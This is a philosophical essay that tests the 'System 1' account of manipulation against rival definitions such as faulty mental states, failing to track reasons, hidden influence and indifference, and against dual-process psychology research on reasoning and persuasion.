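A defender of the System 1 test can accept this objection more easily than Gorin's. If a shop or a government adjusts the background so that certain reasons seem more attractive, the aim version can count that as targeting System 1 and letting System 2 follow, as Rasmussin did. The objection also needs some limit, because Kamphorst and Kalis hold that such factors always have some bearing on a person's rationality, so their presence alone can't make an influence manipulative. In Lucrative Suicide and the careful version of Trust Me, James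 and the would-be liar adjust no background factors and work entirely by giving people reasons.

### Is it only deception?

Defenders of the test can accept Gorin's stories as described but deny that they involve manipulation. They might say, for example, that these are cases of deception, because Jones pretends to be religious and the man in Trust Me pretends to be honest.

This reply protects the test from Election only if an act of deception cannot also be an act of manipulation. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that Iago's lies to Othello were not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats Iago as a natural example of a manipulator.

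Some philosophers instead say that all manipulation is deception. Radim Bělohrad gives the fullest argument for this view, which Cohen (2023) reconstructs in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* Bělohrad argues that manipulators always hide their intentions, which gives the other person a false belief about them, and that causing this false belief is deception. The argument would explain what is wrong in several of Gorin's cases, but it wouldn't save the System 1 test, because a deceiver can mislead someone who is thinking carefully.

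Cohen rejects the argument in any case. He describes a daughter who sees that her mother is using guilt to influence a trivial decision, and who gives in anyway. He also denies that hiding an intention is always deceptive. A shopper who doesn't tell a vendor why she wants something has neither deceived nor manipulated him. Following the philosopher Thomas Carson, Cohen accepts that withholding information can be deceptive when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it.

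James is hard to classify by this standard. Gorin doesn't say that James lied, and Jacques may well have known about the inheritance, but he didn't know what James hoped he would do. If cousins owe each other that much openness, James deceived Jacques by keeping quiet. If they don't, the reply that "it was only deception" fails in the case where the test seems most clearly wrong.

### Motives and concealed plans

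Perhaps James had a terrible motive and the man in Trust Me planned a betrayal, but neither manipulated anybody. One reason to think so is that an honest atheist who knew nothing about Jacques's views on the meaning of life could have given him the same arguments in the same words, and Jacques would have reasoned the same way. If manipulation is something that happens to a person's thinking, either both speakers manipulated him or neither did. A defender of the route version can consistently say that neither did, and add that what James did was worse than most manipulation.

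If James's treatment of Jacques isn't manipulation, the test explains less about why manipulation is wrong. Sunstein objects that a manipulator makes someone else an instrument of his will, and the test seemed to explain that objection. But James uses Jacques in this way through Jacques's own judgment, without any appeal to System 1.

The point about betrayal faces a similar difficulty. The man in Trust Me plausibly manipulated the woman into trusting him, because his two months of carefully chosen advice changed what she believed and whom she relied on. By contrast, a burglar who buys a crowbar is only preparing to burgle, because the purchase has no effect on the householder. Gorin goes further and says that when the woman makes a good choice because of the man's sensible advice, the choice is partly a product of manipulation. That is harder to accept, since anyone could have given her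 the same reasons.

Not every case of this kind involves a bad motive. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she sincerely believes. She also knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to be wary of her position. She thinks he would be mistaken to do so, and she deliberately withholds these facts.

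Anna doesn't lie, and she isn't planning to betray Bob or gain anything at his expense. Breakey still considers this manipulation, because she controls the evidence Bob reasons from and he doesn't know it. He says her method fails a "sunlight test", meaning that it could not work with Bob's understanding and consent. The method doesn't depend on fast thinking, and Anna would prefer that Bob reason slowly and carefully from the evidence she gives him.

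A defender of the test could say that Anna bypassed Bob's System 2 by depriving it of evidence, as the officials did when they said "triple" without giving the starting risk. But everyone who argues for something leaves something out, so the defender needs to say which omissions are manipulative. Breakey says Anna isn't manipulating Bob if she has time only for her most important points, or if she leaves the facts out just to keep the discussion on track. She also isn't manipulating him if he has a compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as jurors do from lawyers. These conditions concern Anna's purposes and Bob's expectations, and a test that included them would depend on much more than which system Bob used.

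Another possible reply to Gorin is that the manipulation lies in the concealed plan and not in the arguments. This is probably the best description of Trust Me. The woman who reads the man's journal has no complaint about any particular piece of advice, but she has good reason to resent the plan behind it. Gorin can agree, because he claims only that people can use good reasons manipulatively, not that the reasons themselves are manipulative.

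If manipulation depends on the speaker's plan, however, two speakers can say the same words to the same listener with the same effect, and only one of them will be a manipulator. The route and sufficiency versions rule this out because they depend only on the listener's thinking, which is the same in both cases. The aim version is about the speaker's intentions, but only about which system he was targeting, and both speakers were targeting System 2.

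One could try to place the fault in the listener's reasoning by saying that people reason badly when they rely on an insincere speaker. Klenk considers a similar argument in defense of a different theory and finds it nearly circular. If the voters' mistake was to act on insincere influence, then manipulating people means roughly getting them to break a rule against being manipulated. The voters also had no way of knowing that the politician was insincere. A rule that speakers ought to be sincere makes more sense, but then it was the politician who broke it, and there was nothing wrong with the voters' reasoning.

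Gorin's position is also open to objection, because if a person manipulates whenever he chooses reasons for their effect rather than their quality, then a lawyer who gives a jury sound arguments only because they will win the case is a manipulator. Breakey can excuse the lawyer because the jurors know what to expect. Gorin refutes a definition in his 2014 article without offering another, though he later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

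His argument also relies on readers agreeing with him about the cases. *Online manipulation* raises the worry that the intuitions behind such arguments may have limited scope. Surveys could collect intuitions from a wider range of people, but it isn't clear how much they would settle if "manipulation" is a technical concept. The surveys by Khon and colleagues asked about advertisements and marketing tactics, not about anyone like James. Readers who think Green is an ordinary politician, or that the man in Trust Me never got as far as manipulating anyone, can set those two cases aside. Setting aside Lucrative Suicide is harder, because it means accepting that James did not manipulate his cousin.

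## Rival definitions: faulty reasons, hidden influence and indifference

Anyone who thinks James manipulated his cousin needs a definition that doesn't depend on which mental system he addressed. Philosophers have proposed several, and two very different cases help compare them. In Trust Me, a man gives a woman two months of honest advice so that she will believe a later lie, which he never gets to tell. In the other case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. He might ask at breakfast, in the car and at bedtime until his mother, who knows exactly what he is doing, buys it.

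### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle proposed in 1996 that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone fall short of certain ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Ideally, people believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, want what they think they have most reason to want, and feel what suits the situation. The ideals that count are the ones the influencer accepts for the other person. Manipulation resembles lying in this respect, since a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. Iago fits the definition well, because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy.

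This definition judges influence by whether it moves a person's mental states towards an ideal, rather than by which system it works through. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the listener becomes sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. The description may work entirely through System 1, but it moves the listener towards the ideal, so Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation.

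Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* gives two pairs of cases that show the appeal of this approach. In the first case of the first pair, Janice's father thinks her holiday in Brazil is a waste of money, but he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she cancels out of guilt. In the second, Janice has embezzled from her employer, and her father tells her it was wrong until guilt makes her return the money. He uses guilt both times, but he manipulates her only about the holiday, where he knows the guilt is excessive. In the other pair, a homeowner bakes cookies before showing buyers round, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window. The smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie. The System 1 test does not easily distinguish the cases in either pair.

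Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. If Janice's father secretly gave her ecstasy to make her more agreeable, he would impair her judgment, but Barnhill wouldn't call that manipulation. She therefore requires the influence to be direct. She also excludes lying and intimidation, though she admits she has no principled way of doing so. Her 2014 definition adds that the manipulated person must fall short in ways that typically or probably don't serve their self-interest.

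Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals matter. Jason Hanna prefers objective ones, while Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent. The choice affects whether sincere fanatics count as manipulators. If a demagogue frightens his audience about a harmless minority that he truly believes is dangerous, he doesn't manipulate them on Noggle's version, because he thinks their fear is appropriate, but he may well do so on an objective version.

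Noggle's definition covers Trust Me, because the man tries to give the woman a confidence in him that he knows is misplaced. It has more difficulty with a case from Klenk, in which a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, knowing that their protests will win him support from his own base. He is using their anger to help himself, but he isn't trying to produce a faulty emotion, because anger is a reasonable response to sexism.

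The standard objection is that the definition leaves out pressure. A nagged parent believes nothing false, and annoyance is an appropriate response to repeated requests. Noggle himself says in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation that nagging, charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail do not seem to involve trickery, and that it isn't clear they produce any faulty mental state.

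### Failing to track reasons

Some definitions instead concern how the influence relates to a person's reasons. Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". An honest persuader wants the other person to do something because there is good reason for it, and chooses a method that lets her see that reason. A manipulator fails to do at least one of these things.

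Gorin's early draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes three ways of breaking it. In the first, the manipulator knows there is no good reason for the other person to do what he wants. For example, he drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, and offers her drinks, so that she will relapse and he will get the promotion they are competing for. In the second, there are good reasons, but they matter to him only as a means, as in Trust Me. The man would not have bothered with the advice if he had known that the woman was gullible enough to believe him anyway.

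In the third, the manipulator is moved by the other person's good reasons but uses a method unrelated to those reasons. Mildred, who has dementia, refuses to go to hospital with an infection. She often mistakes her son Nathaniel for her late husband, so he waits until she does, then pretends to be her husband and asks her to go. He wants her to go because she needs treatment, but that isn't why she agrees.

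These definitions replace the two systems with a standard of good reasons. Hanna defines manipulation, or at least some of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. In Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. As a result, that person either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator exploits the person's ability to act on reasons rather than bypassing it.

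Only Gorin's version handles Trust Me easily. Hanna's version doesn't apply, because sound arguments are rational means and the woman deliberates better for having heard them. On Renzo's version, the man intends to interfere with her response to reasons when he lies, but it is hard to see how his good advice interferes with anything.

On Gorin's version, the nagging teenager probably manipulates his mother, since he would nag just as hard for a phone he didn't need. On Hanna's version, it depends on whether he wears down her judgment or she calmly decides that peace is worth buying the phone. Renzo could say that she buys it for the wrong reason. But peace and quiet is a real reason, even though the teenager created it by nagging. Gorin and Renzo both need to explain why it doesn't count.

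This is part of the standard objection to these definitions, that there are many kinds of reason, such as objective and subjective, or moral and prudential. Jacques responded perfectly to the reasons he thought he had, but perhaps very badly to the reasons he really had. Hanna and Renzo could therefore reach opposite verdicts on James if they chose different kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders say which reasons they mean.

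### A standard for politics

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea avoid some of this difficulty by asking what influencers think of the reasons they give. They developed their criteria for politics and public policy, and set two requirements that influence must meet to be non-manipulative.

- **Suitable reasons:** the influencer thinks the reasons he offers really do support the conclusion, even if he has other reasons for not accepting it himself.
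- **Testimonial honesty:** he intends to give relevant and truthful information, and he doesn't hide anything pertinent to his intentions.

The British tax office once wrote to late payers that nine out of ten people pay on time, and payments rose. On these criteria, the letter was manipulative only if the officials responsible thought that other people's paying on time was no reason to pay, or knew the figure was false or irrelevant. It doesn't matter whether a taxpayer thought about the letter or just felt embarrassed. The reasons also needn't be good. A woman who urges a friend to get vaccinated because none of her vaccinated friends has fallen ill is reasoning badly, but she isn't manipulating her friend if she finds the argument convincing.

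James clearly fails these criteria. He may sincerely think that his arguments count against the existence of God, but he doesn't think they are a reason for Jacques to die. The man in Trust Me fails the honesty condition, since he hides what his advice is for. The teenager is harder to classify. If the reason he offers is that he badly wants a phone, he is honest and believes it is a good reason. If the reason is that he won't stop asking until he gets one, he probably doesn't think it supports buying a phone.

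One objection is that people can fairly argue from premises they don't accept. An atheist might point out to a Christian that Christian beliefs require generosity to refugees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Dowding's earlier conditions as ruling out reasons that the persuader doesn't accept, which would make the atheist a manipulator. The newer wording avoids this result for persuaders who accept a reason but think something else outweighs it, but not obviously for the atheist, who doesn't think scripture is a reason for anything.

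Another difficulty is that some influence offers no reasons. Planners sometimes plant trees closer together before a sharp bend so that drivers slow down instinctively. Dowding and Oprea accept that this is manipulation unless the planners disclose it, but they consider it mild if the planners would willingly explain it. People who consider manipulation a serious charge may find this definition too broad.

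### Hidden influence

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that works in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The second condition excludes cases where the person could easily have noticed, such as when an absent-minded customer misses a large sign in a shop.

This definition identifies manipulation by whether the target is aware of the influence, rather than by which of the two systems it appeals to. It agrees with the System 1 test about subliminal images and many framing effects, but the two disagree about an example that Gorin takes from the philosopher Carol Rovane. Someone wants you to take your umbrella and knows that you always take it when your housemates take theirs. He removes their umbrellas from the stand. You notice that they are gone, infer that your housemates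 have taken them, and take yours. He has manipulated you, even if you reasoned slowly and carefully. The hidden-influence definition gives the right answer in this case, but the route version of the System 1 test does not.

In Trust Me, the woman knows that the man is giving her advice and that it affects what she believes, but she doesn't know what the advice is for. The definition therefore covers the case if hiding the purpose of an influence is enough to make it hidden. Bělohrad and the political theorist Gregory Whitfield both define manipulation in terms of concealed or obscured intentions, so they can easily count the man as a manipulator.

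Open nagging is the standard counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because neither the influence nor the intention is hidden. Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure his intentions and make them deniable, but a teenager who has asked for a phone fifteen times can hardly deny that he wants one. Guilt trips and peer pressure can be just as open.

Bělohrad has two replies to such cases, and Cohen rejects both. The first is that even if a target sees through the manipulation, the manipulator could not succeed if he stated his intentions outright. Cohen answers that some manipulation can succeed even when fully disclosed, citing growing evidence that placebo pills can work even when doctors tell patients they are placebos.

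Bělohrad's second reply is that open cases are really coercion. Cohen points out that an adulterer could then excuse himself by proving that somebody had openly seduced him. A husband and wife who knowingly seduced each other would also be coercing each other, which is absurd. If the mother had spent the rent money on the phone, she could not tell the landlord that her son's nagging had forced her to.

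A defender could instead say that open nagging is annoying but not manipulative. That is reasonable for some nagging, but much harder to accept for an open guilt trip, which many people would give as their first example of manipulation.

### Indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by a kind of indifference. A manipulator wants to have some effect on another person, but he doesn't choose his method in order to reveal reasons to her. Revealing reasons means helping someone to do what reasons support because she recognises those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument, so the definition doesn't limit honest influence to unemotional reasoning.

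Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, though it may be. Likewise, a manipulator may give people excellent reasons if they work. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this attitude indifference. He dropped his earlier term, "carelessness", because it suggested someone lazy, while many manipulators plan with great care.

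Under this definition, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method, rather than on which system it appeals to. As expected, both cases count as manipulation. The man in Trust Me chose good advice because it would win the woman's trust, and the teenager chose nagging because it works on his mother. Klenk also applies the definition to systems that have no intentions, such as YouTube's "watch next" feature. The feature serves to keep people watching, and it picks videos regardless of whether the viewer has a reason to watch them.

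Klenk's view is close to Gorin's, but it concerns only the method, not whether the result is good for the other person. In his example, a marketer puts up a poster that accurately describes the benefits of a new medicine. To avoid manipulating the people who walk past, the marketer needn't care about their lives. It is enough that he chose a method that shows them why they might want the medicine.

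In an earlier paper, Klenk tries to make this precise with two conditions. The influencer's method must reveal reasons, and he would have chosen a different method if it had not. Anyone who violates either condition is a manipulator. But the politician who wins votes with good arguments about an environment she doesn't care about seems to satisfy both. If her voters respond only to good reasons, she would have dropped any argument that didn't reveal them. The later wording avoids this problem because it depends on why she chose the method, and she chose to reveal reasons only as a way of winning.

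The main worry about the later wording is that it covers too much. Suppose the teenager discovers that his mother responds well to evidence, and he prepares an accurate comparison of phone prices and repair costs only to get his phone. On Klenk's definition he is still manipulating her, although most parents would welcome what he did. Klenk can reply that manipulation isn't always wrong. He accepts that lovers may manipulate each other innocently and that parents often manipulate small children. He also admits that he still has to specify what revealing reasons involves and avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

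The table compares how the definitions treat the two cases, using Gorin's version for reasons.

| Definition | What replaces the two systems | Is Trust Me manipulation? | Is open nagging manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty mental states | A norm for beliefs, desires and emotions | Yes, because the trust is misplaced | Not obviously |
| Failing to track reasons | A standard of good reasons | Yes | Probably |
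| Dowding and Oprea's criteria | The influencer's sincerity | Yes | Depends on what reason the teenager is offering |
| Hidden influence | The target's awareness | Yes, if a hidden purpose is enough | No |
| Indifference | The influencer's grounds for choosing a method | Yes | Yes |

### Why manipulators so often use System 1

All these definitions are compatible with the observation behind the System 1 test that manipulators often rely on fast thinking. If manipulation means producing faulty beliefs and emotions, it is easier when people aren't checking for faults. But a forger with good enough documents can mislead someone who does check, and the description of the starving children relies on fast thinking to correct a fault.

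The explanation is similar if manipulation means failing to track reasons. Gorin observes that a manipulator will often have to interfere with someone's deliberation when she has good reason not to do what he wants and is able and motivated to act on that reason. He doesn't have to interfere when her reasons already favor doing what he wants, as in Trust Me.

The connection is closest for hidden influence, because people usually can't observe their own automatic processing. But a person may notice an automatic reaction, such as a pang of guilt, and know who caused it. She may also reason slowly from evidence without knowing that someone arranged it, as in the umbrella case.

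On Klenk's view, a manipulator uses whatever works, and quick reactions are often easier to trigger than careful thought. He will change his method if his target is more careful. Reliance on System 1 is therefore some evidence of manipulation, just as a salesman's hurry is some evidence that his product is bad.

### Trickery, pressure or no definition

Trust Me and the nagging teenager may be hard to cover with one definition because they are different things. Joel Rudinow took roughly this view in 1978. He first proposed that people manipulate by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness, but then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness. That left deception or playing on a weakness. Barnhill describes one of his examples, in which a wife seduces her husband to keep him from his weekly poker game and immediately admits it when he accuses her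 of manipulating him.

A definition of this kind covers both cases. The man in Trust Me deceives the woman about his purpose, and the teenager plays on his mother's limited patience. But joining two conditions with "or" doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation partly belongs to both coercion and deception, which fits a bully who exaggerates how much a victim's friends will despise him. Her suggestion fits less well when the friends' scorn is real and nobody exaggerates it.

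In his 2025 book, Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure produces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own judgment of what is best. If the mother still thinks she shouldn't buy the phone as she pays for it, the teenager has manipulated her. If she has decided that a quiet house is worth the money, she has made no mistake, and on this account he hasn't manipulated her. Some people will find that distinction sensible, but others will think he did the same thing to her either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether the claim about akratic choice will convince people.

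Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no definition of manipulation will work. She listed features associated with it, including deceptiveness, ulterior motives, pressure, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation. In her view, none of these is sufficient, no single one is necessary, and there is no sharp rule for which combinations are enough. Barnhill finds Ackerman's view tempting, though she proposes a definition of her own.

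Cohen develops a similar view in his 2025 book. He thinks that cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble clear examples of it, with no sharp boundary. In his view, the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism holds the concept together, and features such as exploiting a psychological vulnerability or a lack of openness make the metaphor more fitting.

Sophie Gibert is sceptical for a practical reason, arguing that people can settle important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Sunstein has doubts about any single definition, but *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers a working definition of manipulation as influence that doesn't respect someone's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Whitfield disagrees with Sunstein, and argues in *On the concept of political manipulation* that manipulation is a single concept and that political thought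 needs a definition of it. He says liberal thinkers since Locke and Mill have concentrated on coercion and said much less about other ways of undermining people's agency.

If Ackerman is right, the System 1 test turns one or two common features of manipulation into a definition. Playing on non-rational impulses would still count towards a case being manipulation, but a case could qualify without it. Trust Me has ulterior motives and deceptiveness, while the nagging has pressure and very little else from her list. But a list of features gives people no way to settle disagreements about a case such as the teenager with his price comparison.

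## Does psychology support a line between two systems?

The System 1 test depends on a distinction that psychologists have argued about for more than twenty years. Nobody can use the test to settle disputes about manipulation if psychologists can't tell the two kinds of thinking apart. Even if they can, the test loses much of its appeal if the distinction has little to do with what people resent about manipulation.

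*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) illustrates the traditional dual-process view with a puzzle. A player wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance of winning, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one. The traditional explanation is that System 1 responds quickly to the larger number of red marbles, while comparing the proportions requires System 2. On this account, many people never make the comparison because they avoid mental effort.

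Suppose a fairground stallholder runs this game and hangs a sign over the large tray saying "Nine winning marbles!" The sign is true, and it saves him a little prize money. If the traditional explanation is right, then under the System 1 test he manipulates the customers who go by the number of winning marbles, but not the ones who work out the odds. Later research makes that conclusion much less clear.

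### Do the features come in two bundles?

Psychologists often distinguish the two systems by awareness and control, as well as by speed and effort. System 1 is supposedly unconscious and hard to control, and System 2 conscious and controlled. Critics doubt that these features reliably occur together. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul complained in 2009 that two-system theories lacked conceptual clarity and rested on too little evidence. David Melnikoff and John Bargh went further in a 2018 article, *The Mythical Number Two*, arguing that nobody had shown that awareness, efficiency, intention and control go together, and that there was good reason to think they don't.

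An online essay, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, collects some of Melnikoff and Bargh's examples. A skilled typist starts typing intentionally but isn't aware of each keystroke. In another example, people are asked what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone who is new to the puzzle can't help thinking first of 10 cents, but that answer comes to mind only because they are trying to solve the puzzle. The process is both intentional, supposedly a mark of System 2, and uncontrollable, supposedly a mark of System 1.

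These mixtures matter because people object to different features in different cases. People shown a subliminal picture aren't aware of it. Someone being guilt-tripped usually knows it but can't easily stop feeling guilty. A customer facing a hurried sales pitch may be aware and in control but has no time to think. "System 1" could cover all three complaints if the features always occurred together. If they don't, a defender of the test has to say which one makes an influence manipulative. Choosing lack of awareness would turn the test into a version of the hidden-influence definition, which has trouble with open nagging, while choosing speed would make a shouted warning manipulative.

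### A narrower definition

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) accept much of this criticism. Stanovich had introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, but both now discourage them, partly because "System 1" covers many different systems in the brain. They still distinguish two types of processing, which they define by very few features. Type 1 processes run autonomously whenever something triggers them and make little demand on working memory. Type 2 processes use working memory and make hypothetical thinking possible. Someone considering a move to Lisbon has to keep the imagined move separate from her actual life, an ability Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling.

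On this view, speed, awareness and the other features often accompany one type of processing but don't define it. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had objected that six either-or features can combine in 64 ways, while a two-system theory would permit only two. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory in psychology could meet that standard, and that theirs doesn't have to because it doesn't require the features to always occur together.

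They also think the evidence for two types is good. Some comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", but only 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions, such as "some millionaires are not rich people". Later researchers put people under time pressure or gave them something to memorise, which should interfere with Type 2 processing but not with Type 1. Logical accuracy fell and belief bias grew. If the extra burden had just made people guess, belief bias should have shrunk too.

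In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, with De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Valerie Thompson, used the narrower definition to answer Melnikoff and Bargh, arguing that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference between the types. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh respond that a defining feature that correlates with nothing can't produce predictions. They also quote all but one of their critics describing Type 1 processes elsewhere as fast and undemanding. Their response is a little unfair to Evans and Stanovich, who do predict correlations, though only under certain conditions. For instance, they expect Type 2 thinking to go with correct answers when a problem is unfamiliar and people are motivated to get it right.

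The narrower definition gives the System 1 test a clearer meaning but weakens the case for it. An influence would be manipulative if it worked without much use of working memory, and it is hard to see why anyone should resent that in itself. People resent not noticing an influence, being unable to resist it, or having no chance to think. On Evans and Stanovich's account, these only tend to accompany Type 1 processing.

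Evans and Stanovich describe the belief that Type 1 processing is inherently biased as perhaps the most persistent fallacy about dual-process theories. An experienced sports fan can often predict results well without reflecting, and someone who reflects can apply the wrong rule. Type 1 processing works well in what they call benign environments, where familiar cues are a good guide. An environment can become hostile when other people work out which cues trigger Type 1 processing and arrange them for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do.

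That describes the stallholder well. But the environment is hostile because somebody exploits the cues. Planners who space trees to slow drivers before a bend also arrange cues that trigger quick reactions. To distinguish the two cases, we have to consider whose advantage the cues serve, and an ends-neutral test rules that out.

### Right answers that come first

De Neys raises a different problem, about an assumption he calls exclusivity. Many dual-process theorists have assumed that only deliberation, not System 1, can produce the correct answer in puzzles like the marble trays. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. On the traditional account, people who answer "5 cents" first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves.

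Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast Logic?*, tested that order of events with a two-response experiment, in which participants answer each problem twice. They first give whatever answer comes to mind while working against a deadline, memorising something unrelated, or both. Immediately afterwards, they see the problem again and can take as long as they like. The deadline and memory task are meant to prevent deliberation the first time, so that comparing the two answers shows what deliberation added.

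De Neys reports that, across studies with the bat-and-ball puzzle and other classic problems, people who end with the correct answer have often had it from the start. Some start with a wrong answer and correct it, but this is less common. If correct answers required deliberation, it should be the more common path. The finding doesn't mean that most people get these puzzles right. The pattern is similar in moral dilemmas, where people who decide that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five have typically given that answer immediately.

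Experiments that restrict deliberation support the same conclusion. In Lawson, Larrick and Soll's (2020) large study of classic reasoning problems, time pressure and similar constraints reduced accuracy from 62% to about 52%. Deliberation evidently helped, but people with little chance to deliberate still gave about five sixths as many correct answers as people who could think freely.

Even people who give the wrong answer often seem to sense a problem with it. Researchers compare the original marble problem with a version in which the large tray holds 11 red marbles, so that both the number and the proportion favour it. In the original version, where the large tray is the wrong choice, people who choose it typically take longer and feel less confident, though a few studies did not find this. Some of the stallholder's customers may therefore feel uneasy about the large tray without knowing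 why.

A sceptic can say that people still deliberate a little before the deadline. Tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually haven't changed the results, but De Neys concedes that this can't settle the matter, because no fixed number of seconds marks the point where intuition ends. The sceptic's objection therefore can't be conclusively refuted, which is a weakness in it. For the same reason, the strict System 1 test can't be applied just by timing people's responses.

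Psychologists also disagree about how people reach the fast correct answers. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* reports an experiment with problems in which a description of a person suggests one answer and the make-up of the group suggests another. Its results support the view that people can grasp the logical structure through Type 1 processing. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* examines the possibility that people only match superficial features of the problem.

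If people can grasp a good reason quickly, the strict route version of the test has a problem. Suppose a customer is about to choose the large tray when her friend points at the small one and says "one in ten". She sees at once that this is better than nine in a hundred, and changes her mind. He gave her a relevant reason and she understood it, but she barely used System 2. The route version therefore implies that he manipulated her, which is absurd. Faden and Beauchamp's definition avoids this result because it refers to understanding instead of System 2, and people can understand something without deliberating.

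### Deliberation that only justifies

Slow thinking is also less reliable evidence of honest influence than the test requires. In a classic experiment, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Only around 10% of people choose those two. Most choose A alone or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions those symbols. When researchers ask why, these people defend their choice as logical rather than saying that the symbols caught their attention.

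De Neys and others have since revised the two-system picture to allow for this. In the version summarised in *The Dual Process model*, people may have several intuitions at once, some logical and some not. When two of them are about equally strong, deliberation is more likely to overturn the leading one. When it doesn't, people use any further thinking to justify that intuition.

One of the stallholder's customers might feel drawn to the large tray, think for a full minute and decide that with more red marbles her hand is more likely to land on one. She uses working memory and can give her reasons, but the sign has already determined her choice, and her reasoning only makes her more comfortable with it. The route version doesn't clearly settle her case. Under the sufficiency version, the stallholder probably didn't manipulate her, because he left her plenty of room to reflect and she did.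 Under the aim version, he can still count as a manipulator if he chose the sign for its pull on quick thinking.

Not all deliberation works like this. Some people do correct their first answers, and the ten-point difference in Lawson and colleagues' study is not trivial. But how long someone thinks doesn't show whether the thinking affected their decision.

### One process or two?

Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people 60 choices between two hypothetical stocks. For each choice, a table showed what four experts predicted about each stock and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the other to take their time and reflect.

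In one task, the experts had been right 94, 79, 73 and 63 times out of 100. The best expert recommended both stocks, the second recommended only stock B, and the other two recommended only stock A. Someone who follows the most accurate expert to recommend just one of the stocks will choose B, while someone who weighs all the predictions will choose A, because the two weaker experts together slightly outweigh the second. Researchers can use choices like these, along with decision times and confidence ratings, to estimate which procedure each person used.

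If deliberation were a separate, rule-based process, more people in the reflective group should have followed step-by-step rules, but Forst and Glöckner found no sign of this. For most people in both groups, the best fit was a model in which all the evidence and both options influence one another simultaneously until they settle into a coherent pattern. The instructions did affect the reflective group, who took much longer, felt they were deciding more consciously and made choices closer to the statistically correct ones.

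This result comes from one task that showed all the information on a screen, and the instructions encouraged deliberation in one group without preventing intuition in the other. People who have to search for information, or imagine consequences that nobody has listed, might use a different process. But if the result holds more widely, intuition and deliberation differ in how long and how carefully people do much the same thing. The strict test would then have no line between two systems to rely on, though how much someone deliberated could still matter.

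Even if there are two types of processing, reflection relies on automatic thinking, as Hansen and Jespersen pointed out. Few people can multiply 17 by 24 instantly, but many know automatically that 10 times 24 is 240 and can hold that result in mind while working out the rest. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues on this basis that deliberation largely consists of automatic steps that people connect through working memory.

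### Two routes to persuasion

Research on persuasion bears more directly on the test than research on logic puzzles, which manipulators rarely use. The most similar theory that has been tested is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" here means thinking about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to think take the central route and assess the arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on shortcuts, such as how attractive the speaker is. Petty and Briñol explain in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that an earlier approach had made persuasion seem unlikely when people weren't thinking much, although numerous studies showed that it happens.

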